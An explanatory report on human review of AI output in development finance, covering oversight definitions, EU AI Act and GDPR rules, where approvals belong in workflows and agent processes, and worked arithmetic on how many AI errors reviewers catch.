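# Human review of AI output in development finance: what it means, where it is required and how many errors it catches

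## What human-in-the-loop means and how development banks use AI

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person must approve, change or reject an AI system's output before it can take effect. Development banks, public institutions that lend and invest for policy aims such as rural credit, housing or infrastructure, commonly promise this oversight when they adopt AI. A model may sort project documents, draft a tender or flag a suspicious loan file, but a member of staff must check the result before anyone acts on it. This stage of the work is called the review step.

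Suppose a loan officer at a national development bank receives a file of about 600 pages on an irrigation project, containing a feasibility study, an environmental assessment, accounts and letters. An AI system has condensed the file into a two-page summary, which she must sign before it goes to her manager as part of a financing proposal. According to the summary, the project will displace nobody, but page 212 of the environmental assessment lists eleven households in the area that the reservoir will flood. She would see the mistake at once if she turned to that page, but she has almost no chance of catching it from the summary alone, because the sentence is clear and consistent with the rest of the summary.

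Banco Português de Fomento, Portugal's national promotional bank, has used roughly similar software, an internal assistant named Fomento.AI, since January 2026. Staff ask questions in ordinary language, and it writes answers based on the bank's own legal, financial and operational documents. Employees must verify the answers and consult the original documents for consequential decisions, according to the Public Development Finance Research Program at Peking University (2026), which surveyed the use of AI at such banks. Under a similar rule, the officer would have to go back to the 600 pages, but she would still have to work out which ones to read.

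### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system's output goes no further until a person approves it, so a summary stays in the officer's queue while she is on leave. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it, and the output goes through unless that person steps in. Human-in-command refers to higher-level decisions about whether the bank uses the system at all, for which tasks and under what rules. A director who withdraws the summarising software after a run of complaints exercises command, even without having read any of the summaries.

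Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, trace the three terms to the European Union's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI and tie them to risk, with a human in the loop where the risk is medium or high and on the loop where it is low. In two of their clinical trial examples, a researcher is in the loop when confirming each patient that an AI has picked as eligible, and staff are on the loop when software processes reports of non-serious side effects and they handle only the ones it cannot interpret.

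Sources don't always apply these labels consistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate human-in-command with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety prediction, which is human-in-the-loop by the definition above. They also give financial fraud detection as an example of human-on-the-loop, whereas Fannie Mae, the US government-sponsored buyer of mortgages, describes its fraud-detection software as human-in-the-loop because investigators decide what to do about each flag. Both descriptions can fit the same software, because a flagged file is held until an investigator acts, while an unflagged file may proceed without anyone checking the AI's judgement. It is therefore safer to ask which outputs need a person's decision before they take effect than whether a whole system has a human in the loop.

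The phrase has other meanings in neighbouring fields. In simulation, it means that a person operates part of the simulated system, as a trainee pilot does in a flight simulator. In machine learning, it usually refers to people who label data or correct a model during development. In the debate on autonomous weapons, a human in the loop must initiate the weapon's action, a human on the loop can abort it, and a weapon with the human out of the loop needs no human action. The weapons usage is the closest to the one in banking because both depend on whether the machine must wait for a person before it acts.

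### What a review step needs in order to be real

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which named, trained people monitor a system and intervene in it. This is stricter than the human-in-the-loop definition, which a signature box can satisfy on paper. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They say people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of human control. A bank's reviewers therefore need information, competence, time and the authority to reject AI output.

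The officer needs the AI's source documents as well as its summary. If each sentence of the summary has a page reference, she can check the claim about displacement in a minute instead of searching for it. But page references don't help her find omissions. If the software had left out displacement altogether, she would have had to know for herself what a summary of an irrigation project should contain.

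Human review depends on the reviewer's competence. A financial analyst, for example, may not know that a bank's rules can treat the loss of farmland as resettlement even where nobody loses a house. Gaube and colleagues assign domain experts to check individual outputs and developers to check the system's technical behaviour. The Peking University program recommends AI training for all staff, including programme officers and risk analysts, so that they can question an output instead of accepting or rejecting it uncritically.

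AI probably strains the time requirement most, because it speeds up writing far more than checking. Nation Thailand reported that Michael Osborne, a senior procurement specialist at the World Bank, told a 2026 conference that AI can cut the time needed to finish an evaluation report from months to under 30 minutes. A reviewer still has to read the bids to check the report against them. At two minutes a page, the irrigation file would take the officer 20 hours, and a bank that bought the software to save those hours is unlikely to budget for them. So most review will be partial, and the errors a reviewer finds will depend a good deal on which parts they choose to read.

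Kandikatla and Radeljić use "authority" to mean the independence to question and challenge an output instead of deferring to it as the work of an infallible expert. A formal right to reject the output may not be enough to give the officer that independence. If she has to write a new summary herself by Friday whenever she rejects one, she has a reason to let a doubtful sentence pass.

Even an officer with all four sees one file at a time. If the software leaves displacement out of every irrigation file, each officer sees only one omission and nobody notices the pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results in aggregate and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts.

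### Development banks and the project cycle

The Peking University program uses five criteria to define a public development financial institution. The institution must be a stand-alone entity, have funding beyond periodic transfers from a government budget, actively pursue public policy aims, and have its corporate strategy steered by a government. Its main products must be loans, equity investments, guarantees or other instruments from which it expects to get its money back. More than 550 institutions in 155 countries meet these criteria, and they hold an estimated US$23 trillion in assets. Development banks are the largest group, alongside public equity funds and public guarantee funds. The criteria are broad enough to include Fannie Mae, which few readers would think of as a development bank.

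Development banks handle many documents that have no standard format, which is much of the reason AI appeals to them. The documents follow the project cycle, which the World Bank divides into six stages. *Investment Project Financing* (2023) is the Bank's directive on loans for specific projects. It assigns most decisions in the cycle to management, and the main approval to the Board or, for some loans, to management.

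| Stage | Main documents | Who prepares them | Who decides or signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Outline Project Paper; public information document; environmental and social summary | The Bank's project team | Management decides whether to continue preparation |
| Preparation | Feasibility studies, technical designs, environmental and social assessments | The borrower, usually with consultants | Management decides whether to appraise, where the project needs that decision |
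| Assessment | Updated public documents; draft legal agreements | The Bank's team, working with the borrower | Management authorises negotiations |
| Negotiation and approval | Final Project Paper; loan agreement | The Bank's team, after negotiating with the borrower | The Board or management approves; the parties then sign the agreement |
| Implementation | Tender documents and progress reports; Implementation Status and Results Report | The borrower for tenders and progress reports; the Bank's team for the status report | The borrower carries out procurement; the Bank releases loan money |
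| Completion and evaluation | Completion report, a self-evaluation | The Bank's team, with the borrower's input | Management submits it to the Board; the Independent Evaluation Group validates it |

The directive predates a new operating model that the World Bank introduced in 2026 to speed up approvals, delegate more decisions and concentrate oversight on riskier operations. Concentrating oversight makes early risk classification more important. At the concept decision, management decides whether to continue preparing a project and confirms its environmental and social risk class, under the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing*. If a faulty summary left out the eleven households at that point, the project might be put in a lower class and receive less scrutiny from then on, which could make the error less likely to be found.

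Several people may sign within a single stage, and their signatures mean different things. The World Bank's *Procurement in IPF and Other Operational Procurement Matters* (2026), a procedure for procurement under investment project financing (IPF), sets out five roles:

- A recommender gathers the facts, analyses them and prepares the proposal.
- An adviser comments on the part that falls within their specialty, within seven business days. The recommender must consider the advice but need not take it.
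- A clearer attests that the proposal meets the essential requirements of their specialty.
- A concurrer reviews the entire proposal, which cannot go forward without their agreement.
- A decider considers the entire proposal and commits the institution to action.

A recommender who cannot settle a material disagreement takes it to the concurrer and then to the decider, who can pass it further up the management chain.

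In these terms, the officer with the irrigation file is a recommender. An environmental specialist who acts as clearer is the person most likely to catch her mistake. The concurrer and the decider must consider the whole proposal, but it is much shorter than the file behind it, and they have some reason to assume that the recommender has dealt with the facts. Four more people could sign without opening page 212, so adding signatures after the AI's summary adds review of the facts only if somebody goes back to the source.

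The European Investment Bank (EIB), the European Union's lending institution, divides a project into seven stages: proposal, appraisal, approval, signature, disbursement, monitoring and repayment. Appraisal takes between six weeks and 18 months. The EIB prescribes no standard set of documents for a proposal, so its staff start from whatever feasibility study and financing plan the project's promoter sends. After appraisal, the Management Committee passes a financing proposal to the Board of Directors for the final decision. An approved proposal becomes a loan only when the parties sign a finance contract, which contains a technical description of the investment. The EIB pays out the loan after signature, once the borrower has met the conditions for disbursement. An error in a summary may need only a correction if it is caught before signature, but after that it may be part of the contract.

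### Measuring the AI and measuring the reviewer

Suppose a bank uses AI to search 1,000 project documents for those that involve resettlement, and 100 of them do. The AI flags 120 documents, of which 90 involve resettlement. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of resettlement documents that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. It makes 40 errors: 30 false alarms and 10 misses.

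A reviewer now checks all the flagged documents and no others, which is natural when the bank uses AI to reduce reading. Coverage is the share of the AI's errors that reach a reviewer. Here it is 30 out of 40, or 75%, because the reviewer sees the 30 false alarms but not the 10 misses. Catch rate is the share of errors reaching a reviewer that she finds and corrects. If she removes 24 of the 30 false alarms, her catch rate is 80%.

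Sixteen errors remain after the review. Six are false alarms that the reviewer let stand and might have caught by reading more closely. The other ten are resettlement documents that were never flagged, so nobody read them, and checking the flagged documents more carefully would not have found them. These ten are probably more serious, since a missed resettlement can leave families without compensation, while a false alarm wastes an hour of staff time. A software vendor can measure precision and recall on test documents without a reviewer, so neither measures how well a bank's review step works.

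Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. For example, a reviewer may read that a landowner sold a plot voluntarily but leave the resettlement flag in place because the system put it there. Automation bias lowers the catch rate but does not change coverage.

### What banks have published about their use of AI

Much of the public evidence on AI in development banks comes from press releases, speeches and project documents. For its June 2026 survey, the Peking University program used a large language model to screen all the news published on the official websites of public development financial institutions from the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The researchers then checked the results by hand, removing general announcements about digitalisation and keeping cases with a concrete use of AI in internal functions, services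 to the public or core work such as risk and compliance. Twenty institutions remained, five multilateral development banks and fifteen national ones.

Twenty out of more than 550 is not an adoption rate, because the survey may have missed banks that keep their AI internal or publish only in local languages, as the researchers acknowledge. Its coverage is also uncertain because a model did the first screen. Checking by hand could remove irrelevant items that the model had let through, but it could not recover relevant items that the model had missed, and the survey does not estimate how many there were. The researchers state that no AI system made decisions about selecting or excluding cases. That may be true of the final choice among the candidates, but the first screen excluded any items the model failed to pick up.

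The survey sorts the uses into four areas. Client access includes the voice agents that NABARD, India's rural development bank, has put into cooperative banks for customers who cannot easily use text. Operational execution covers tools such as the automated mortgage assessments of Freddie Mac, another US government-sponsored buyer of home loans. Risk management includes fraud detection at Fannie Mae and a World Bank model that forecasts refugee arrivals in Uganda four to six months ahead. Knowledge management includes Fomento.AI and AVA, a World Bank assistant that answers questions from a curated library of research.

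The researchers found that most of the cases describe system launches without evaluating the results, and many of the systems are still pilots. Some cases do include results. In tests on past data, the refugee model's best forecasts differed from recorded arrivals by 9.2% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 12.16% for South Sudan. Regular users of AVA reported saving roughly 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week. But the survey gives no error catch rate for any of the 20 institutions and no count of the outputs that staff rejected, so it cannot show whether review at these banks finds errors.

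It nevertheless presents the human role as secure. It describes NABARD's voice agents as keeping a human in the loop because they would pass complex requests, such as loan approvals, to staff. Under the stricter definition, a voice agent that tells a farmer her balance is not under human-in-the-loop review, because nobody approves the answer before she hears it. That may be a sensible way to handle a balance enquiry, but the phrase can be used so loosely that a bank's use of it is weak evidence of what its staff check.

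### Accuracy and accountability

Kandikatla and Radeljić say human review ensures accuracy and accountability but causes some delay. Review improves accuracy if fewer wrong outputs take effect, which a bank can test by counting errors before and after review. It provides accountability if an identifiable person with the power to decide answers for the decision and can explain it to those it affects. Testing accountability requires checking who held which powers and what happened when something went wrong.

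A bank can hold someone accountable for a document without catching its errors, or the reverse. If the officer signs the faulty summary, the officer is accountable for it, but eleven households are still missing from the proposal. A second AI system that compared the summary with the file might find the households, but it could not be held accountable for the loan. The Peking University researchers describe a new counter system at the Agricultural Development Bank of China that logs who approved which operation, when, and on the basis of which data. Such a log is good evidence of who approved a transaction, but it provides little evidence of whether that person read the data.

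Another concern, which Kandikatla and Radeljić cite, is that a person in the loop becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures that began in an opaque system. An officer with 20 minutes to review a 600-page file and no practical way to refuse the summary would find it hard to avoid that blame.

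## Where a person must make the decision

A bank officer may have to check an AI output because a law requires human oversight, because the bank's operating rules reserve a decision for a named person, or because the bank has adopted AI guidelines. Regulators and courts enforce laws, while a bank's board and management enforce its operating rules. Management can usually rewrite a voluntary guideline without outside approval. The duties also differ in what they cover. The officer with the irrigation summary probably has no duty under European AI law, even if her bank is in Lisbon, but the bank's own rules will require someone senior to decide whether the project goes ahead.

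### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. Most of the article concerns design and requires the provider, meaning the developer, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, here the bank, to carry out. These safeguards and measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

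Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret the output correctly
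- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A person with all these powers may still not have to approve anything. Article 14 requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification, and has no equivalent rule for lending. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and migration. A bank could therefore in principle satisfy the article with a human-on-the-loop arrangement, if the risks allowed it.

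Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in a legal analysis of the clause that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on providers. A bank that buys a scoring system can therefore expect warnings or training material from the vendor. But the vendor doesn't set the number of files an officer must clear in a day, which may matter more. An officer who knows about automation bias can also still accept a wrong score.

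### Which lending uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act contains a closed list of high-risk uses. The most important entry for development banks is point 5(b), which covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The Act includes them because a score often determines whether someone can get a loan, a home or an electricity contract, and because scoring can be discriminatory.

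The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would apply point 5(b) to much of what national promotional banks do for individuals. The Commission counts subsidised loans, guarantees and repayable advances as essential services. Its examples include publicly backed loans for first-time buyers and home renovation, student support, and social microcredit.

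A system that assesses only companies is outside point 5(b). So is one that also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Sole traders count as natural persons, so point 5(b) seems to cover a farmer who borrows in her own name. But under the draft, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is also outside point 5(b) when it uses only business data. That distinction will be hard to apply to a smallholder whose farm and household share one bank account.

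A high-risk system stays in that category even if a person reviews its output. The Commission reasons that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules by having an officer sign every credit score.

Point 5(b) does not cover several related uses, including systems that only set prices, value collateral or monitor existing loans for internal prudential purposes, and systems whose main purpose is detecting financial fraud. The treatment of fraud detection is not fully consistent across credit and public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists software that flags suspicious applications for public benefits as high-risk, even though a case handler investigates each flag, because a flag can delay or suspend the benefit.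 A fraud flag can also delay a loan, but the Act makes an express exception for fraud detection in credit.

Classifying a project report usually falls outside the high-risk rules because Annex III has no entry for it. Software that searches an irrigation project's file for signs of resettlement doesn't evaluate anyone's credit or eligibility. Similar software might be high-risk if a bank used it to decide which households qualified for compensation, since point 5(a) covers eligibility for essential public assistance.

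Even within the listed areas, the Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. The exemption doesn't cover systems that rank documents or label them as more or less useful, and it never covers systems that profile individuals. The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, but only if the case handler must review the relevant information in the original reports. A similar condition would require the irrigation officer to check the environmental assessment itself, but none applies to her because the eleven households have not applied for anything.

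The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, draft general principles, 2026). The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

### When the rules start to apply

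The high-risk rules for credit scoring do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Systems on the EU market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that buys a scoring system in mid-2027 might therefore use it for years without having to comply with Article 14, unless the bank counts as a public authority. Whether a state-owned lender does could be legally unclear.

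Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A bank preparing now therefore has the wording of Article 14 but no harmonised standard for oversight.

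### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to credit decisions about individuals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

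The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender relying on the contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. This human intervention is a safeguard after a machine has made the decision. If a human is genuinely involved beforehand, the decision falls outside Article 22.

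In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for banks to use an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which is to let software decide and have an employee sign. In that case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It maintained that its clients made the decisions.

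The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not have the information to explain it.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual does not invoke it. Commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises how much the ruling depended on the factual finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

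A bank can look for the same pattern in its own records. Suppose a promotional bank's software scores 200 housing-loan applicants below the threshold, and loan officers refuse 196 of them. Although an officer signed every refusal, the 98% refusal rate suggests that the score came close to deciding them. The rate isn't conclusive, since the officers may have read each file and found that the score was right. The bank would need evidence of this, such as notes on facts that the score didn't include. It also cannot know exactly what refusal rate counts as "almost all", because the phrase doesn't specify a percentage. The reasoning probably extends to a score that a bank produces for itself, although SCHUFA's scores passed from one company to another.

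An individual's credit score can thus fall under both the AI Act and the GDPR. A topic label on a project report usually triggers neither rule, even when the project will flood people's homes, because the label isn't a decision about an identifiable person.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that this would abandon the general ban. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the Commission's redesign of the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize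 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article remains the law for now.

### Decisions that operating rules reserve to people

Much development lending takes place outside the EU, and multilateral banks have legal immunities, so their own operating rules often matter more than either law. Under the World Bank's rules, for example, only management can make the concept, appraisal and negotiation decisions. The main approval must come from the Board or, for some loans, from management.

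An AI system cannot make these decisions unless the bank changes its rules. The rules are therefore a strong form of human-in-the-loop control over the decision, but a much weaker one over the material it is based on. If software proposes a risk class for the irrigation project, a specialist can clear it and management can confirm it, as the rules require, without anyone opening the environmental assessment.

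A person should check a proposed risk class before the bank uses it to decide who reviews the project next, because the class also affects how much scrutiny the project receives later.

### Voluntary guidelines on AI

Banks can use guidelines to cover the preparatory work that operating rules leave open. The World Bank Group's guidelines on the responsible use of AI appear as Appendix B of the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's AI strategy (2026). In that strategy, the Independent Evaluation Group also commits to basing its use of AI on the principles of good evaluation, without compromising quality or rigour. To apply this standard for finished work, staff still have to know who checks which output, and against which source.

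Banco Português de Fomento has a more specific rule, which requires staff to consult the original documents for consequential decisions. But an officer could reasonably wonder whether a draft risk class counts as one or is just a step towards one. If the bank leaves that to her, how much she checks will probably depend on how busy she is.

### A test for placing the review step

A bank can settle most such cases by asking four questions about an error in the AI's output:

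- How much harm would it do, and to whom?
- Could the bank undo it?
- Would the person it affects know about it and be able to contest it?
- Would a later stage reveal it in time?

If an error could do serious harm that the bank cannot fully undo, a person should check every output before it takes effect. If the harm is serious but reversible, a later check may be enough, provided that the error would be found, either by a reviewer who goes back to the source or by an affected person who receives the decision with reasons and has a practical way to appeal. Otherwise, a person should check these outputs before they take effect too. If the harm is minor, the bank can check a sample.

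A later stage counts as a check only if someone there will look at different evidence. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that people had a chance to contest an error. The eleven households, for example, cannot object to a sentence in an internal paper they have never seen.

The table applies the test to five tasks, on the assumption that the AI's output would otherwise go straight into use.

| Task | Harm from an error | Can the bank undo it? | Can the affected person contest it? | Would a later stage reveal it? | Where the check belongs |
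|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a consultant's report for staff | Usually small | Yes, until someone relies on it | Rarely, as outsiders don't see it | Often, if a specialist reads the original | On a sample, plus any passage that a decision relies on |
| Tagging completed projects by theme | Small for one report, larger if it skews a published finding | Yes, by changing the tag | Rarely | Unlikely for reports that the AI failed to tag | On a sample of tagged and untagged reports, before publication |
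| Summarising an environmental assessment for the concept decision | Serious, as families may lose land without compensation | Only partly, once construction starts | Not while the summary is internal | Only if someone rereads the assessment | Against the assessment, before management confirms the risk class |
| Scoring bids for a contract | Serious for the bidders and the project | With difficulty after signature | Yes, if losing bidders learn the reasons | Sometimes, in a review of the contract | Before anyone announces the winner |
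| Approving or refusing a loan to an individual | Serious, including lost housing or unaffordable debt | Partly, though the home may have gone to another buyer | Yes, if the applicant receives reasons and can appeal | Bad approvals show up as arrears, but wrongful refusals rarely show up | Before the bank tells the applicant |

A bank may discover within months that it wrongly approved a loan, because the borrower misses payments. It never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its refusals look better in its records than they are. This is a good reason to review refusals at least as carefully as approvals.

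The answers also depend on how the bank uses the output. The translation software in the first row might instead translate a notice telling households when they must claim compensation. A family could lose its claim if the date is wrong, so someone who reads both languages should check the notice before the bank sends it. The Commission's draft guidelines exempt translation of benefit applications from the high-risk rules because translation doesn't determine eligibility. That is normally true, but a translation that drops "not" from an applicant's answer could decide the case.

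Checking before use takes time that banks adopted AI to save, but the test can also remove checks. Suppose a bank produces 2,000 internal translations a year and spends ten minutes checking each, or about 333 hours in total. Checking a random 5% instead would take about 17 hours. At two minutes a page, the time saved would be enough to read 9,500 pages, nearly 16 times the length of the 600-page irrigation file. The bank could use it to read the critical parts of many files.

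### When an AI agent acts between approvals

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or payment software. Someone reviewing an AI-written summary sees one output and decides whether to use it, but an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result, and each action can depend on earlier ones.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of completing 40 actions without an error. About one run in three would contain at least one error. Real errors are often linked, so this figure is only a rough guide, but an agent that rarely gets a single action wrong can still need close supervision over a whole task.

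Suppose a borrower asks a bank to release €400,000 for work on an irrigation canal. An AI agent checks the invoices against the contract, updates the payment file, emails the borrower to confirm that the money is coming, and then instructs the payment. The bank requires an officer's approval just before payment, because that is when the money leaves. By then, the borrower may already have told the contractor to continue because of the email. If the officer then finds that an invoice covers work nobody has done, she can stop the payment, but the borrower has already read the confirmation.

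The approval therefore has to come before the first action that the bank cannot undo, which in this example is sending the email. A later approval may still prevent further harm, but for the email it is only monitoring.

The first irreversible action is sometimes hard to spot. For example, a search in an outside database may reveal that the bank is investigating a particular company. A change to one internal record is easy to reverse, but 5,000 changes may be impractical to reverse if other staff have already used the new data. Someone who knows the work should go through the agent's tools and consider what would happen if the agent used each one wrongly.

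A bank can also redesign the process so that the irreversible action comes later. The agent can save emails as drafts, make changes in a copy of the records and put payments in a queue. An officer can then review more of the work at once, while everything is still reversible. This slows the process somewhat. Besides the agent's closing message, the officer needs to see the invoices, the contract terms and a record of what the agent did, as well as the exact recipient, amount and account number. If any of those details changes after she approves, the approval should lapse.

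*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates recommendation, decision and execution for similar reasons. It also distinguishes controls on the data an agent can see from controls on the tools and actions available to it, and places the latter at the moment the agent acts. For the canal payment, this means the payment system should refuse the agent's instruction until it has a valid approval from the officer. Telling the agent to ask first is a weaker safeguard, because it depends on the agent following that instruction correctly.

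A stop button like the one Article 14 requires is still useful, but it can prevent only actions the system has not yet taken. An officer who presses it after the eleventh of 40 actions also needs to know what the first eleven changed. Gaube and colleagues argue that systems that act autonomously over many steps need new forms of oversight, partly because greater agency can produce new kinds of anomaly.

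Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, splitting a task among several AI agents would not avoid the high-risk rules. The Commission would assess linked systems as one system if together they influence a decision in a high-risk area. A document sorter that is exempt on its own would lose that exemption in a chain of agents that ends in a personal credit decision.

The bank also has to decide what the agent should do if the officer doesn't respond. If it waits, the canal payment may be late. If it pays after 24 hours without an objection, the officer is no longer in the loop for that payment.

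## How many errors a review step can remove, and how to measure it

A bank can put a person at the right point in a workflow and still let most of the AI's errors through, because the reviewer never sees some of them (low coverage) and overlooks others (a low catch rate). Suppose the AI produces N outputs and a share e of them are wrong, which makes N × e errors. With coverage c and catch rate d, reviewers remove N × e × c × d errors, which leaves:

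errors left = N × e × (1 − c × d)

For the earlier resettlement search, this gives 40 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 16.

Suppose a bank's AI writes 10,000 summaries of project documents, and 200 of them (2%) contain a serious error. If reviewers check a random 30% of the summaries, or 3,000, they should see about 60 of the errors. With a catch rate of 60%, they correct 36 and leave 164, more than four fifths of the total. Even perfect reviewers would leave 140, because the other 7,000 summaries go unread.

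These figures are illustrative, and 60% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Reviewers do much better on some other tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Catch rates vary so much that a bank can't rely on one from another field.

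### How reliable current models are

The error rate also depends on the task, and on whether the AI has to be right once or every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 groups of four, and each group repeats the same task with different details. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, their average score fell to 86%.

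If errors had been independent across tries, those models would have got all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time. They did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial problem, but models rarely failed the other three versions. Some errors will therefore remain after a second attempt, or even after a switch to another model.

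Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Reading text in images was one of the models' weakest tasks and one of the easiest for people, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that also covers reading text in images, found similar weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their scores don't give an error rate for bank documents, but the scores are a good reason to measure the error rate on scanned files separately.

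Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 summaries are based on scans, with an error rate of 6%, and 8,000 are based on digital text, with an error rate of 1%. The first group contains 120 errors and the second 80, for the same total of 200 as before. If the bank reviewed only the 2,000 summaries of scans, it would cover 60% of the errors. At the same catch rate, it would remove 72 errors, twice as many as random review removes with 3,000 reviews.

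### Sending doubtful outputs to reviewers

Many systems can also attach a confidence score to each output. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, from asking it whether its answer is true, or from asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. The bank can then send the least confident 30% to reviewers. If that 30% contains 70% of the errors, reviewers see 140 errors, correct 84 and leave 116, with no more reviews than before.

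That 70% may be optimistic. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested this kind of routing with three small open models on questions about company filings. The 30% of answers selected for review contained between 44% and 60% of the errors, depending on the model and the type of score. In the worked case, that would leave between 128 and 147 errors. The comparison is rough, because Wang's models got 30% to 40% of the answers wrong and larger models may produce better scores. In a financial example in *Pinocchio* (2026), the least confident half of the outputs contained 83% of the errors.

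Routing works badly for errors that the model makes confidently. A model that reads a smudged 3 as an 8 may do so every time, so its repeated answers agree and the score is high. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. On one of his two question sets, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong. When reviewers could check a fifth of all answers, they received only 7% to 25% of the confident errors if the answers were selected using scores based on the model's output. They received 26% to 40% if the scores were based on the model's internal activations, but a bank can use such scores only if it runs the model itself.

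In the worked case, 60 errors are among the 7,000 summaries that the system rates as safe. Reviewing only doubtful summaries would miss these errors, but a random sample is as likely to include them as any others. The bank could therefore use 2,700 of its reviews on doubtful summaries and 300 on a random sample of the rest. The sample would probably contain only two or three errors, but results pooled over several batches would show whether coverage was really near 70%.

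*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, also favours combining review of AI-flagged cases with ordinary review. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. With ordinary review added, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 24 met it.

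Routing can change the catch rate as well as coverage, because some errors are easier to correct than others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, and reviewed the top 20%. Ranking them only by the risk of error left 88% of the wrong answers uncorrected. Ranking them by severity and ease of correction as well left 72% uncorrected, although almost the same number of wrong answers went to review. The test used fixed rules instead of human reviewers, so the percentages may not carry over to bank staff. The difference is still plausible, because an analyst can correct a wrong total from the table beside it but may have to reread the whole study to correct an overstated conclusion.

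### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the bank has one person review all 10,000 summaries, and she catches 60% of the 200 errors. She corrects 120 and leaves 80. If a colleague then reviews everything and catches 60% of those 80, 32 remain. The usual calculation for two independent reviewers is 200 × 0.4 × 0.4.

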